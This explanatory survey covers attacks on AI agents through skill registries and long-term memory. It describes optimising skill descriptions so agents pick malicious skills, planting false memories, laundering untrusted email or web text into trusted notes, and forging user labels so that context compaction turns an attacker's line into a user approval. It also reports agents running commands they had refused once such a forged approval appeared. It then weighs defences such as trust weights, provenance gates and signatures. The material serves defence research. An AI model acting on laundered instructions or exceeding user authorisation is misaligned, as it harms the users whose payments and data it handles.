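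The attack on the shortlist added about 20 tokens to the file to bring its vector closer to a category word such as "email" or "travel". When the tokens were optimised against the embedding model that did the ranking, the altered file scored higher than the original in 86% of cases. It reached the top ten in 80% of cases and the top three in 56%.

Each altered skill competed with only the top 20 skills in its category, so a skill placed at random would reach the top ten about half the time and the top three about 14% of the time. The direct attack clearly did better than that. Additions optimised by trial and error against a different embedding model did little better than chance, reaching the top ten about 50% of the time and the top three 14% to 18% of the time.

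ClawHub's ranking also considers popularity. Saha and colleagues approximated it as

*S* = *S*(words) + *S*(vectors) + 0.08 log(1 + downloads).

An altered skill with an average number of downloads beat the baseline in 74% of cases. In a test against the newest skills, an altered version with no downloads won 94% of the time at launch but only 40% after the genuine skills had collected an hour's worth of downloads. A popularity term can therefore help established skills, as long as the download counts are genuine.

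To test the agent's final choice of skill, the researchers added one sentence to a skill's description and offered the agent both versions. The sentence exaggerated what the skill could do, urged the agent to use it, or claimed that it was well maintained or trustworthy. Across four models, agents chose the altered version 77.6% of the time, although both versions did the same thing. Exaggeration and urging worked best. In a separate test, a local copy of a registry's screening process often failed to block malicious skills that had been rewritten.

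#### From search to selection in one attack

Wording that ranks a malicious skill highly in search may not lead the agent to select it, so attacks can succeed at each stage separately without succeeding at both. *MetaCascade* (Wen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) counted an attack as successful only if the same malicious skill ranked in the top five and the agent then selected it. The study tested two agents, Hermes and OpenClaw, on 7,690 tasks, using four collections with 102,368 skills in total.

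The attacker downloads a genuine skill and has a language model write eight versions that describe the same abilities differently. Four provide material for a new name and description, and the other four act as competitors. Another model repeatedly chooses between the new entry and these competitors. When the new entry loses, the attacker's model infers what its description lacked and revises it, for up to three rounds. The attacker then publishes the copied skill under the best name and description.

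Without defences, the attack succeeded 74.24% of the time on average, compared with about 39% for the best existing method. The malicious skill ranked first in half of the searches and in the top five in 93%, so the agent chose it roughly four out of five times that it was shortlisted. Without the rounds of competition, the success rate fell to 50%, even though the skill ranked first almost as often. The agent would presumably choose an unaltered copy some of the time too, so the full 74% should not be attributed to the rewriting.

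The attack's success rate averaged 63.33% across four defences tested separately. SkillScan, a security scanner, was the most effective, reducing the rate to 54.65%. SkillResolve, which groups skills with the same capability before scoring them, left it at about 64%. Grouping near-identical skills can reveal that they compete, but it does not establish which one is safe.

Wen, Deng and colleagues tested a malicious skill in collections of 17,810 to 29,543 skills, without changing any skill's category. The malicious skill nearly always reached the shortlist, because a description that closely matched the task was enough to rank it above thousands of unrelated skills. A category filter would mainly remove those unrelated skills, so it would probably do little to stop this attack.

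### What a ClawHub listing can establish

To decide whether to trust a skill, an agent might check other fields in its listing, such as its owner, popularity or scan results. Xiong and Zhang examined these fields for the 65,175 skills public on ClawHub in June 2026, nearly twice as many as three months earlier.

Almost every listing (99.8%) named an owner. This identifies the account behind a skill but doesn't show whether the account holder is honest or wrote the skill. Most listings (78%) had neither stars nor comments. Of these listings, 84% of those whose files could be analysed contained text suggesting that the skill used sensitive capabilities, such as running commands or accessing the network. Such capabilities are often legitimate, but few users had left any public sign that they had checked.

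Popularity did not reliably predict even whether a skill would stay in the catalogue. Xiong and Zhang tested seven features, including downloads, stars and number of versions, and none was consistently associated with staying listed. The association with downloads changed direction between March and June.

Nearly all listings also carried results from three automated scanners: a language model, a program that checks for fixed patterns, and VirusTotal, which combines results from many antivirus products. Of the 61,990 skills with a clear result from all three, at least one scanner flagged 24,148, but all three flagged only 446. Most flags meant "suspicious". The language model marked 22,862 skills that way and just one as "malicious", though the registry may already have removed others. Blocking only "malicious" skills would therefore have ignored nearly all of the language model's flags.

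To check the scanners' results, two reviewers judged 180 skills without seeing the scans. They looked for any concern that deserved human attention, including concerns other than malice. The sample came from the 276 skills whose exact files the researchers could recover, so the rates may not hold for the whole catalogue. Within that pool, the language model caught 61% of the skills the reviewers considered worth flagging, VirusTotal 25% and the pattern checker 22%. The reviewers' judgements implied that about 24% of the skills no scanner had flagged still deserved attention. An agent that installed any skill with three clean scans would have accepted those skills too.

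## Trust scores in ranking: why a single weight can do too little or too much

Software can record which channel an item came through, even when the item's text and scan results don't show whether an agent should rely on it. A trust score turns that record into a number that a ranker can combine with similarity. In the memory system Karunanidhi tested, a fixed table converts five trust labels into scores: 0 for untrusted, 0.5 for unknown, 0.7 for internal, 0.85 for privileged and 1 for system.

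Like the label behind it, the score does not measure truth. A web page with a shop's correct opening hours scores 0, while a user who misremembers them scores 0.7 or more. The score is still practical because the software can assign it without knowing which statements are true. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) instead describes a system that estimates how reliable each source is and gives more reliable sources more weight in a vote on the answer.

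### How large a similarity advantage outweighs trust

Karunanidhi's ranker adds five terms: similarity, trust, the item's past usefulness, its age and other provenance metadata. If two items are equal on the last three, the order depends on

score = *w*ₛ × similarity + *w*ₜ × trust,

where *w*ₛ and *w*ₜ are the weights on similarity and trust. An untrusted item *U*, with a trust score of 0, ranks above an internal item *T*, with a score of 0.7, when

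*w*ₛ sim(*U*) > *w*ₛ sim(*T*) + 0.7 *w*ₜ,

which rearranges to

sim(*U*) − sim(*T*) > 0.7 *w*ₜ / *w*ₛ.

The right-hand side is the margin, the similarity advantage an untrusted item needs to outrank a trusted one. The system shipped with *w*ₜ = 0.15 and *w*ₛ = 0.60, which gives a margin of 0.7 × 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.175. Karunanidhi also tested *w*ₜ = 0.35 and *w*ₛ = 0.45, which raise it to 0.544. The false statements in the experiment reused the wording of the questions, which gave them a similarity advantage of 0.32 over the genuine evidence, well above the first margin and well below the second.

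Suppose the purchasing agent searches its memory for a supplier's account number and finds three items with the following similarities.

| Item | Trust | Similarity | Score at *w*ₜ = 0.15 | Score at *w*ₜ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with the account number | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.441 | 0.497 |
| Email announcing a new account | 0 | 0.88 | 0.528 | 0.396 |
| Internal memo about another supplier | 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.321 | 0.407 |

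At the lower weight, the email ranks first despite its label. At the higher weight, the contract outranks it, but so does a memo that is barely relevant to the question. If the supplier really has changed banks, the genuine email gets the same score as a forged one.

### The test with 360 false memories

Karunanidhi tested both settings on 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark in which the evidence for each question is buried in a long chat history. Each question had its own memory of roughly 250 exchanges, and the system retrieved 15 of them for a model to answer from. For each question, another model generated a wrong answer and three short exchanges asserting it. In one of these exchanges, a user who has 20 Spotify playlists asks how many there are, and the assistant answers 15.

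These 360 exchanges, none of which content screening caught, had the untrusted label, while the genuine history had the internal label.

| Condition | Accuracy | Planted share of retrieved items | Planted item ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.850 | 0% | 0% |
| Attack, no trust weight | 0.300 | 20.0% | 100% |
| Attack, *w*ₜ = 0.15 | 0.317 | 20.0% | 87% |
| Attack, *w*ₜ = 0.35 | 0.475 | 8.8% | 2% |

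Without a trust weight, the system retrieved every planted exchange for every question, since three items are 20% of 15. The shipped weight moved a few planted exchanges out of first place but kept none out of the prompt, and its effect on accuracy was indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.80). The higher weight did improve accuracy, but it recovered only about a third of what was lost. A planted item then ranked first for only 2% of questions, but the model still answered more than half of all questions incorrectly. False statements lower in the list apparently still affected its answers.

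An attacker who refined the false statements against the retriever would probably have a larger similarity advantage. The test also covers only one memory system, one embedding model and one answering model.

Screening can do better when it compares a new statement with what the memory already holds. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested such a check in *MemPoison*, a benchmark of 1,227 memory attacks. The check detects conflicts with trusted memories, such as a different email or web address combined with a word like "replace" or "switch". It cut the success rate of attacks that used a single false record from 45% to 5%. However, a genuine notice of new bank details also contradicts the old record and announces a replacement, so such a check would tend to block honest changes too.

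### When untrusted items are harmless, or necessary

In the first test, all of the attacker's text was labeled untrusted and nothing else was, so the label revealed which text was malicious as well as where it came from. Karunanidhi therefore built two more collections in which the label predicted malicious text less reliably.

The first collection contained the same attack, but 18.7% of the memories were harmless exchanges labelled untrusted, which made up about 94% of the untrusted material. Raising *w*ₜ from 0 to 0.35 still increased accuracy from 0.317 to 0.700. Karunanidhi acknowledges that this result overstates the benefit, because none of the harmless exchanges held evidence for an answer, so removing them reduced distractions without losing anything useful.

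The second collection contained no attack, but the exchanges with the answers were labeled untrusted, as they might be if an assistant had learned the facts from web pages or tools. Accuracy was 0.858 without a trust weight and 0.042 with *w*ₜ = 0.35. With that weight, the system retrieved none of the needed evidence for any of the 120 questions. The model declined to answer in 96% of cases, so the agent lost information but mostly did not pass on falsehoods.

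Few deployed systems would have all their evidence labeled untrusted. Karunanidhi expects the loss to grow in proportion to the share of questions whose evidence is labeled untrusted, so an agent with a 10% share would lose about 10% of its answers. This estimate is extrapolated from the formula, and nobody knows what share is typical in deployed systems.

The higher weight also suppressed harmless untrusted exchanges more than planted ones. Harmless exchanges fell from 6.6% of the retrieved items to none, while planted ones still made up 8.8% in the original test. The two figures come from different collections, but the formula explains why planted exchanges would survive better. Among items with the same label, it ranks those most similar to the question highest, and the attacker had written the planted exchanges to be similar to it.

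### Hiding true information behind a low label

An attacker can exploit this by getting true information into the memory under a low trust label. Karunanidhi's system lets a program declare less trust than it has, but not more. A compromised program that imports supplier contracts could therefore mark them all as untrusted, and the purchasing agent would stop finding them. The contracts would still be in the store, unchanged, and a search for unauthorised increases in trust would find nothing.

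Labeling documents by channel can sometimes help an attacker. Suppose a thief gets a false account number into an internal note, and the supplier emails a warning about the fraud. The warning is labeled untrusted because it came by email, so at the higher weight it can rank below the false note and a dozen loosely related memos. An administrator who cautiously labels a legitimate source as untrusted can accidentally push useful documents down in the same way.

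Karunanidhi describes the higher setting as a means of denial of service, an attack that makes a system unavailable to its users. This form is harder to notice than most because the agent still answers questions for which it has trusted evidence.

### Whether a weight between the two could work

Karunanidhi concludes that no additive weight is usable at the measured similarities, because a weight large enough to resist the attacker also excludes honest untrusted material. But the experiments covered only two settings. Weights of 0.25 on trust and 0.50 on similarity, for example, would give a margin of 0.35, slightly more than the attacker's advantage.

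Whether a middle setting could work depends on what the weight is meant to do. Let *m* be the margin, *a* the attacker's similarity advantage over honest evidence, and *g* the similarity gap between the honest evidence and the fifteenth-best trusted item, which would otherwise take the last place in the prompt.

- To rank a planted item below trusted evidence, the system needs *m* > *a*.
- To keep honest evidence in the prompt when that evidence is untrusted, it needs *m* < *g*.
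- To keep a planted item out of the prompt entirely, it needs *m* > *a* + *g*.

With *a* = 0.32 and *g* = 0.40, a margin of 0.35 would meet the first two conditions. A memory with few trusted items on the same subject might well have a gap that large. But with any embedding model, the second and third conditions conflict whenever the planted text matches the question at least as well as the honest evidence does. A weight between the two tested ones might therefore work better than either, but it would leave false statements in the prompt or keep honest ones out.

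This reasoning assumes that the attacker controls only similarity. Other terms in a score can give the attacker further openings. In *TriShieldRAG*, the trust score of a document is

0.45 × provenance + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance,

where consistency measures how much vocabulary the document shares with the others retrieved. The software drops any document that scores below 0.35. In the experiments, planted documents had a tag that gave them a provenance score of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for unknown sources. The researchers concede that this was unrealistic, because a system that could apply such a tag would already have found the attack. Even with that help, when four of the five retrieved documents were planted, one of them had the highest trust score on 12% to 63% of questions, depending on the collection. Planted documents that support the same false answer share a lot of vocabulary,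 which raises their consistency.

Some designers deliberately keep the trust weight small. *MIRAGE* (2026) scores a claim partly by log(1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of independent sources that support it, and adds half of a trust value for the source's domain. Moving from the least to the most trusted domain adds at most 0.35, while the first supporter adds 0.69. This is meant to stop trust from overriding agreement, but a third supporter adds only 0.29, which a trusted domain can outweigh. The design makes sense when the supporters are independent, but an attacker who can invent two or three benefits from the low weight on trust.

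### Multiplying instead of adding

A ranker can also multiply similarity by trust. An untrusted item *U* then outranks a trusted item *T* when

sim(*U*) / sim(*T*) > trust(*T*) / trust(*U*).

The advantage of multiplying is that a trusted item with no similarity to the question scores zero. Under Karunanidhi's higher setting, it would score 0.245 and rank above any untrusted item with a similarity below 0.544. But when two items have the same label, multiplying still ranks the more similar one higher. If the honest evidence and the planted text are both untrusted, and the planted text matches the question better, no multiplier will keep the evidence and exclude the planted text.

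Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, a defence for government question-answering systems, ranks documents by

similarity × trust^α,

with trust values from 1 for federal law down to 0.1 for unsigned documents. The exponent α sets how much trust counts. At α = 0 it has no effect. At α = 1, an unsigned document must be eight times as similar to the question as an agency publication (trust 0.8) to outrank it, which is impossible once the publication's similarity reaches 0.125. For sensitive subjects the system also excludes documents below a minimum trust value, 0.6 for financial questions and 0.8 for legal and medical ones. Such a threshold excludes untrusted evidence as completely as a very large weight would, though at least the designer has chosen that outcome openly.

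In a small test with 500 passages, the whole system reduced the success rates of five kinds of attack from between 8% and 13% to zero. This is no evidence for trust weighting, because Patil did not test the weighting alone and the results were the same for every α from 0 to 3. The reduction must have come from the other layers, which include signature checks and comparisons with established documents.

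Two other studies did test the multiplier alone, and both found modest protection. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used ten health questions and 120 documents, with trust values from 0.95 for peer-reviewed articles to 0.30 for AI-generated text. The share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 48% to 72%, but the share of deliberately misleading ones fell only from 32% to 28%, and for two questions it rose. When the researchers tried other ranges of trust values on four of the questions, a narrow range removed most of the gain in relevance, and a range wider than the original added nothing. Misleading documents with falsely high source labels were harder to suppress.

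Gao and colleagues ran a much larger test on ten models. They multiplied each memory's relevance by 1.0 if it belonged to the original context, 0.7 if it came from the user, 0.4 if from a tool and 0.3 if from another agent. The table shows the share of answers that matched the attacker's target.

| Attack | No defence | Source weighting |
|---|---|---|
| One false record | 45.4% | 43.7% |
| False claim split across several records | 51.7% | 17.0% |
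| Record that takes effect only in a certain situation | 76.7% | 71.8% |
| All cases | 62.6% | 52.4% |

The split attack works only if the agent retrieves its fragments together. The agent retrieved only three records at a time, so pushing one fragment out of the top three stops the attack. The other attacks need only one record in the top three, and a down-weighted record can stay there if few trusted records match the question. This may be why source weighting hardly affected these attacks.

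Accuracy without an attack stayed at about 94%, but those tests stored only the original context, which had the full weight of 1.0, so they could not have shown a loss of useful low-trust information. A separate control gives some idea of how large that loss could be. When Gao and colleagues had the memory reject every new record, accuracy on questions that depended on a legitimate update was 2.2%, close to the 4.2% that Karunanidhi measured when the needed evidence was untrusted.

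In *MAP-Graph*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) use a shared memory that first removes records the requesting agent has no permission to read, then multiplies the similarity of each remaining record by a trust value. They argue that a missing permission should never merely lower a record's score, because a sufficiently similar record could still be selected, and that trust should not be a filter, because less reliable evidence may still be useful. Separating the two is sensible for permissions, which have a definite answer, but it helps less with trust. The trust value is a product of six factors, so several low ones can shrink it until the record has almost no chance of selection.

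### A cap on untrusted items

Karunanidhi proposes replacing the trust weight with a cap on how much of the retrieved context untrusted items can occupy. The system would reserve a few places for them and fill the rest with trusted material. Karunanidhi has not built or tested this design, and presents it only as an idea drawn from the measurements.

A cap would probably prevent the collapse in the collection where all the evidence was untrusted. With no attacker competing for the reserved places, at least some of the evidence could reach the model no matter how many internal memories resembled the question. A cap would also guarantee a limit on the number of planted items, which no additive weight does.

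The protection looks weaker against an active attacker. In the first test, planted exchanges filled only three of the 15 places and still reduced accuracy to 0.300, so a cap of three would have changed nothing. A cap of one would have let one false statement through. If the system filled that place by similarity, the false statement would also have displaced any honest untrusted evidence. An attacker could use up the quota to suppress true information, much as a low label does under a high trust weight. To prevent this, the system would need a way to choose among untrusted items besides similarity, such as a separate limit for each authenticated sender.

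Karunanidhi notes that the cap works only while the trust label is correct, so an attacker who can get an untrusted statement relabelled as internal escapes it. Every weight and multiplier depends on the label in the same way.

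## Provenance laundering: what happens to labels when text is summarised or merged

An untrusted statement can acquire an "internal" label without anyone tampering with the label field. Suppose the purchasing agent reads the email about new bank details and writes itself a note that says, "Roofing supplier now uses account 4471." The software labels the email untrusted because it came from outside, but labels the note internal because the agent wrote it. When the agent later condenses its notes, the line may become "User pays the roofing supplier at account 4471." The account number is still there, but nothing shows that it came from an email, and the thief has done nothing except write that email. Provenance laundering happens when software summarises, merges or repeats an untrusted item and the result loses its untrusted label or gains a more trusted one.

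### Three routes from untrusted to trusted

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three ways provenance can be laundered. First, the agent can summarise the attacker's text itself. Second, a trusted tool can repeat that text. If the purchasing agent passes the supplier's PDF to the firm's invoice reader, the tool correctly extracts the false account number and returns it as the output of an approved internal system. Third, repetition can be mistaken for independent confirmation, as with invented consensus in web search. If the attacker sends an email, an invoice and a link to a web page, all with the same number, a rule that requires only two supporting items will accept it.

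Louck tested five ways of deciding whether a remembered value may be used to make a payment, change a setting or transfer data. The table gives results averaged over eight models.

| Check before the action | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Confirmed legitimate actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Score for how trustworthy the content looks | 0% | 68% | 100% |
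| Links recording which item came from which | 0% | 47% | 100% |
| Information-flow labels, with memory assumed clean | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Origin fixed when the item is written | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The check based on derivation links resisted repetition but failed against summaries and tools. It treated an item as trusted whenever it found no clear link to an untrusted ancestor. In a smaller test on three models, Louck reversed that default. Attacks through the agent's summaries fell from 78% to 0%, but 74% of attacks through tools still succeeded. The change also blocked all legitimate actions when provenance was unclear, whereas 100% had been allowed before.

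The zeros for fixed origins are less impressive than they look because the attacks had almost no way to succeed. The benchmark gave every item its true origin, and the rule refuses any action whose key value has an untrusted origin and no outside support. All the legitimate actions in the table had outside support. An honest change of bank details without it would have to wait for the user's approval, and Louck did not measure how often such support exists in practice.

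The row for information-flow labels should also be read with caution. It represents systems such as CaMeL and FIDES, which label data as it moves through an agent and restrict how the agent can use it. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) object in *PerMIT* that Louck's version treats everything retrieved from memory as trusted, so its failures do not show that every deployment of those systems would fail. They are defending a rival design, but the objection is sound. Louck calls a clean memory the best-case assumption for this baseline, but that assumption turns off the tracking that might have stopped the attacks, so the row matches the one for no check at all.

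### What Louck's theorems claim

Louck ranks labels from untrusted through agent to trusted. Let *D*(*x*) be the label that a defence gives to item *x*, and let τ be any sequence of the three laundering steps. A defence is malleable if, for some item and some sequence,

*D*(τ(*x*)) > *D*(*x*),

meaning that laundering raises the label without the consent of any trusted party. The security goal is that no item of untrusted origin causes a consequential action unless at least two independent trusted parties support the value or the user has freshly approved that exact action. There are three theorems.

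- A gate that judges items by their content, or by derivation links inferred from content, is malleable and can violate the goal. The counterexample has three steps: store an untrusted item, paraphrase it, act on it.
- If the software does not record an item's origin when it writes the item, the goal can fail.
- A gate meets the goal if it ties authority to the recorded origin and raises it only through independent trusted parties or fresh user approval.

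All three assume that the software always determines origin correctly, using an authenticated channel and never the text. They also assume that the attacker cannot break the cryptography or control the channel through which the user approves actions. If an attacker takes over a trusted tool, the software will label that tool's output wrongly, so Louck requires two supporting parties.

Taken literally, the first theorem is too strong, because a gate that blocks every item regardless of content never lets an attack through. It makes sense as a claim about gates that must allow some remembered items to trigger actions. The second theorem shows only that Louck's own design fails without labels recorded when an item is written, not that every possible design would.

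### What a check of 3,270 states guarantees

Louck described the system in TLA+, a language for specifying states and the steps between them, and ran a program that visits every state the system can reach. The model had three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two supporting parties. With the recommended gate, the model had 3,270 reachable states, and none violated the goal. Unlike ordinary testing, this check is conclusive for a system of that size because it covers every order of events.

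The check covers at most three memory items and two sessions. To extend the result, Louck used an inductive invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that no step can break. The program confirmed the invariant for the small model. Louck then argues by hand that it holds for any number of items and sessions, for example because paraphrasing changes only the text, which the gate never reads. This argument is plausible but has not been checked by machine.

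The larger gap is that, as Jiang and colleagues point out, a proof about a model does not show that a deployed system implements the model faithfully. A developer might forget to pass an email's label through the invoice reader, or a database migration might drop the field. Louck tested the monitor's actual code on 120 configurations and 64 sets of supporting parties, but not all the software that would surround it.

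A real gate also has to trace the account number in a proposed payment to the remembered item that supplied it. Louck's supporting experiments did this by matching text, which an attacker could evade by disguising the value. The design can also miss a value that the model pieces together from several fragments. The guarantee covers only the agent's own actions, so the agent could still tell an employee the false number, and the employee could make the payment.

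### PerMIT: hiding untrusted memory from the agent

Jiang and colleagues reduce the matching problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans and acts. A second model, which has no tools, searches the untrusted memory. The acting model receives only a handle, a reference that reveals nothing about the content. When it uses the handle in a tool call, the software shows the exact value and its source to the user or a verifier model. If the user or verifier approves, the software creates a trusted copy for use with that tool, and the original stays untrusted. Summaries and all tool outputs start as untrusted, so an email's text doesn't become trusted when it is summarised or passed through the invoice reader.

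Machine-checked Lean 4 proofs establish two properties for runs of any length. First, every value that reaches a sensitive tool was either typed by the user or approved for that tool exactly as displayed. Second, if two runs have the same user input, random choices and displays at the gate, the acting model behaves the same way, whatever the hidden memory contains. The proofs cover single-user memory and assume that the software follows the formal model. They don't establish that whoever approves a value judges it correctly.

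The two designs also differ in what an approval covers. Louck's approval works once, for a particular tool, value and amount. PerMIT's covers later uses of the same value with the same tool, so a user who approved account 4471 for one invoice would not see the gate again when the agent paid another invoice to that account. This saves effort, but a single mistaken approval also covers those later uses.

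### How memory writers turn web pages into user history

Experiments suggest laundering is common when a model writes an agent's memories. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, split each test into two tasks. In the first, the agent read outside content and a model condensed it into a memory. In the second, the agent retrieved the memory and could take a high-risk action the user had not requested. In one example, a web page recommended resuming a numbered workflow, and the memory presented that workflow as the user's own.

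The table shows how often outside content appeared in memory as user history or something similar, and how often the unauthorised action followed. One set contained 30 synthetic attacks, and the other contained 96 attacks that used tools from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks.

| Model writing the memory | Laundered, synthetic | Action followed, synthetic | Laundered, AgentDojo | Action followed, AgentDojo |
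|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 87% | 27% | 96% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 87% | 87% | 99% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 57% | 100% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 93% | 100% | 49% |
| Llama3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 13% |
| Mistral-7B | 90% | 80% | 97% | 5% |

When the agent stored the raw text instead, it took the action every time. Summarising therefore made some attacks less effective, but it also removed the evidence a later check would need. These models are small and old, and the prompt did not ask them to keep track of sources.

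A prompt asking for sources in the text of the memory did not solve the problem. With it, the attack success rate in the synthetic tests rose from 87% to 97% for Qwen2.5-3B and stayed at 100% for Llama3-8B. A source named inside a summary is an in-band label, which the agent can ignore.

### Context compaction in coding agents

Laundering can happen without a separate memory system. An agent that works for long enough fills its context window, the amount of text its model can read at once. The software then performs context compaction, in which a model summarises the session and the agent continues from the summary.

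Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, tested summarisation in nine coding agents. Five of them flatten the session into one block of text before summarising it, and mark each passage with a short text label showing whether it came from the user or a tool. An attacker can put the user's label in a web page, followed by a false approval to run a command. The other four keep each message's role in a separate field that the page's text cannot change.

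In the five agents that flatten the session, the summary recorded the false approval as the user's own instruction in 87% to 100% of runs, while in the other four it never did. Each agent had 15 runs spread over three models. In a related test on pi, one of the flattening agents, the same words were laundered 87% of the time with the forged label and 6% without it. The software had already turned an out-of-band label into an in-band one, so the summarising model copied what looked like a user instruction, as its prompt required.

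Dabirsiaghi also ran pi from start to finish, using pairs of sessions whose web pages differed only in the forged line. The attack succeeded in three of the six poisoned sessions, where the agent refused the command before compaction but ran it afterwards, when the user had only asked what came next. In one poisoned session, the summary kept the agent's security concerns but added that "the user has now approved running it". In five of the six clean sessions, the agent still refused the command after compaction. In the other, it ran the command before any compaction.

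Compacting again does not remove the false instruction. Over five rounds with pi, the share of summaries that contained it and the share that attributed it to the user both stayed constant. The agent acted on it less often in longer sessions, running the command in five of five trials with about 26,000 tokens of context and in two of five with about 263,000. A genuine approval from the user gave the same results as the forged one at each length, so the drop does not mean that the agent had detected the forgery.

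The simplest repair is to escape any imitation labels in outside text, altering them so that they no longer read as labels. Dabirsiaghi also tested a check that compares each instruction the summary attributes to the user with the user's actual messages, which the software still has. The check caught 77% of laundered instructions and wrongly demoted 2% of legitimate content. An attacker who knew about it and imitated the user's wording would probably get past it more often.

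#### Where the finished summary goes

Even if a summary keeps roles separate, the agent can still treat the whole summary as the user's words. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, and every one inserted the summary as a user message. Codex is among the agents in which Dabirsiaghi found no laundering. The two results are compatible because Dabirsiaghi measured whether the summary attributed the attacker's line to the user, not how the agent labelled the summary itself.

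The main example is Progent, which derives a list of permitted actions from the user's request and blocks everything else. In one test, the user gave the agent the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The attacker had written the notice, which listed a different account as plain information. After compaction replaced the conversation with a summary, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. When Progent derived its policy from the summary, the policy allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one model writing the policy and 59% with another. It never allowed that payment when Progent used the user's own messages instead.

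Better summarising models do not remove this weakness. Two recent OpenAI models flagged injected instructions as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's account or address, but they mostly left false data unflagged. Fei and colleagues prove a limit that explains the difference. Suppose that a check sees only text, with nothing to establish who wrote it. Let *p*(genuine) and *p*(forged) be how often it accepts a value from a genuine record and from a forged one. Then

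*p*(genuine) − *p*(forged) ≤ *d*,

where *d* is the total variation distance between the two kinds of text, a measure that runs from 0 for indistinguishable to 1 for always distinguishable. If a thief's email looks exactly like a genuine notice of new bank details, *d* is 0, and any such check accepts both equally often. This supports Louck's conclusion about content-based defences without relying on a small model.

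As a remedy, Fei and colleagues give the agent the summary but give Progent only the user's messages, carried across compaction word for word. A cryptographic tag authenticates each message on arrival, and another check ensures that none is missing or out of order, so an attacker cannot hide a cancellation. In 40 attacked sessions, seven attacks succeeded when both the agent and Progent read the summary as a user message, and none succeeded when Progent received the authenticated messages instead. The agent also completed 13 of the user's tasks rather than 9. This rose to 19 when the agent received the summary as a tool result, compared with 27 without compaction.

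OpenAI made a related change to Codex in October 2026. Guardian, the component that reviews Codex's actions, now attributes compaction summaries to the assistant rather than the user. Fei and colleagues rewrote saved summaries to include a false payment request from the user. The earlier version of Guardian approved 5 of 33 such payments, and the new one approved none. Fei and colleagues also built a filter on the same principle and found that it still accepted old user messages replayed through a file that the agent could edit.

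### How a derived item should inherit its label

The cautious rule gives a derived item the lowest trust level among its inputs, so rewriting text cannot raise its trust level. Louck applies this rule to tools as well. Since the software often cannot track how a tool uses its inputs, a single untrusted input makes the whole output untrusted.

The cost is that distrust spreads. If a share *p* of items is untrusted and a summary draws on *n* of them at random, the chance that the summary stays trusted is

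(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With 5% of items untrusted, a summary of 20 items stays trusted 36% of the time, and a summary of five such summaries stays trusted less than 1% of the time. A memory full of untrusted summaries would be nearly useless under a high trust weight like the one Karunanidhi tested, which hid all the evidence labelled untrusted.

Xu and colleagues reduce the spread by labelling each claim separately, according to the least trusted source that supports it. The table applies both rules to a weekly note by the purchasing agent.

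| Claim in the note | Source | One label for the whole note | One label per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The roofing contract runs until June | Stored contract | Untrusted | Internal |
| Roofing invoices need the user's approval | User's message | Untrusted | Privileged |
| The roofing supplier has a new account | Outside email | Untrusted | Untrusted |

This finer tracking needs a reliable record of which source supports which claim. If a model produces that record, an attacker may be able to influence it. Xu and colleagues instead use ordinary software to match identifiers such as account numbers and web addresses. If a match is unclear, the software uses the lowest label among all the retrieved memories. This method works better for account numbers than for general conclusions such as "this supplier is reliable", which may rest on dozens of messages and contain no identifier.

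With every label intact, their system blocked all 629 attacks in a test built from recorded AgentDojo runs. It also allowed every legitimate action, each of which had a recorded user confirmation. When 20% of the provenance labels were missing, it still blocked every attack but allowed only 81% of the legitimate actions. Forged labels weakened security more than missing ones, since 8.8% of attacks succeeded when 10% of the confirmation records were false.

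Merging creates the same risk as summarising, because software that combines two similar memories must either give the result one label or keep both histories. Louck tested this with Mem0, a widely used memory system that rewrites and merges what it stores, and kept the memories' origins in a separate record that Mem0 could not edit. Attacks succeeded in half of the runs without this defence and in none with it. The agent carried out 95 of 96 legitimate actions in both conditions.

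An inheritance rule that only lowers trust also needs a safe way to raise it, or the firm could never accept a genuine change of bank details. Louck requires support from two trusted parties, but this protection depends on the parties being independent. When an attacker controlled two trusted parties that shared an upstream source, 67% of attacks got past a gate that counted supporters individually, and none got past a gate that counted the pair as one. When the attacker controlled two separate parties, attacks got past both gates equally often until Louck raised the threshold to three. For the purchasing agent, confirmation from the supplier's bank could count as independent support, but a supplier directory that copies its entries from the accounts mailbox would only repeat the thief's email.

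## What signed provenance proves, and what it leaves open

Every rule for inheriting labels depends on the first label being right, and Louck's rule for raising trust depends on confirmations that an attacker cannot fake. A digital signature can help with both because it is evidence that someone with a particular key approved particular content, and software can check it regardless of the channel the item came through.

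### Hashes, signatures, certificates and revocation

Suppose the roofing supplier sends the purchasing agent a file that says "Pay invoices to account 4471." To sign it, the supplier's software first computes a hash, a fixed-length number calculated from the file's bytes. With SHA-256, a common method, changing one digit of the account number produces an unrelated hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

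A signature then uses a pair of keys. The supplier keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. If *m* is a statement that includes the file's hash, then

σ = Sign(private key, *m*),

and anyone can run

Verify(public key, *m*, σ),

which accepts or rejects the signature σ. A thief who changes the account number also changes the hash, and cannot produce a new signature that matches the supplier's public key.

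The thief can still sign the altered file with a different key and claim it belongs to the supplier. Certificates are meant to prevent this. A certificate authority checks an applicant's identity, then signs a statement linking the applicant's name to a public key. Another authority may vouch for the first in the same way, so the checking software follows the chain until it reaches a trust anchor, an authority the software already accepts.

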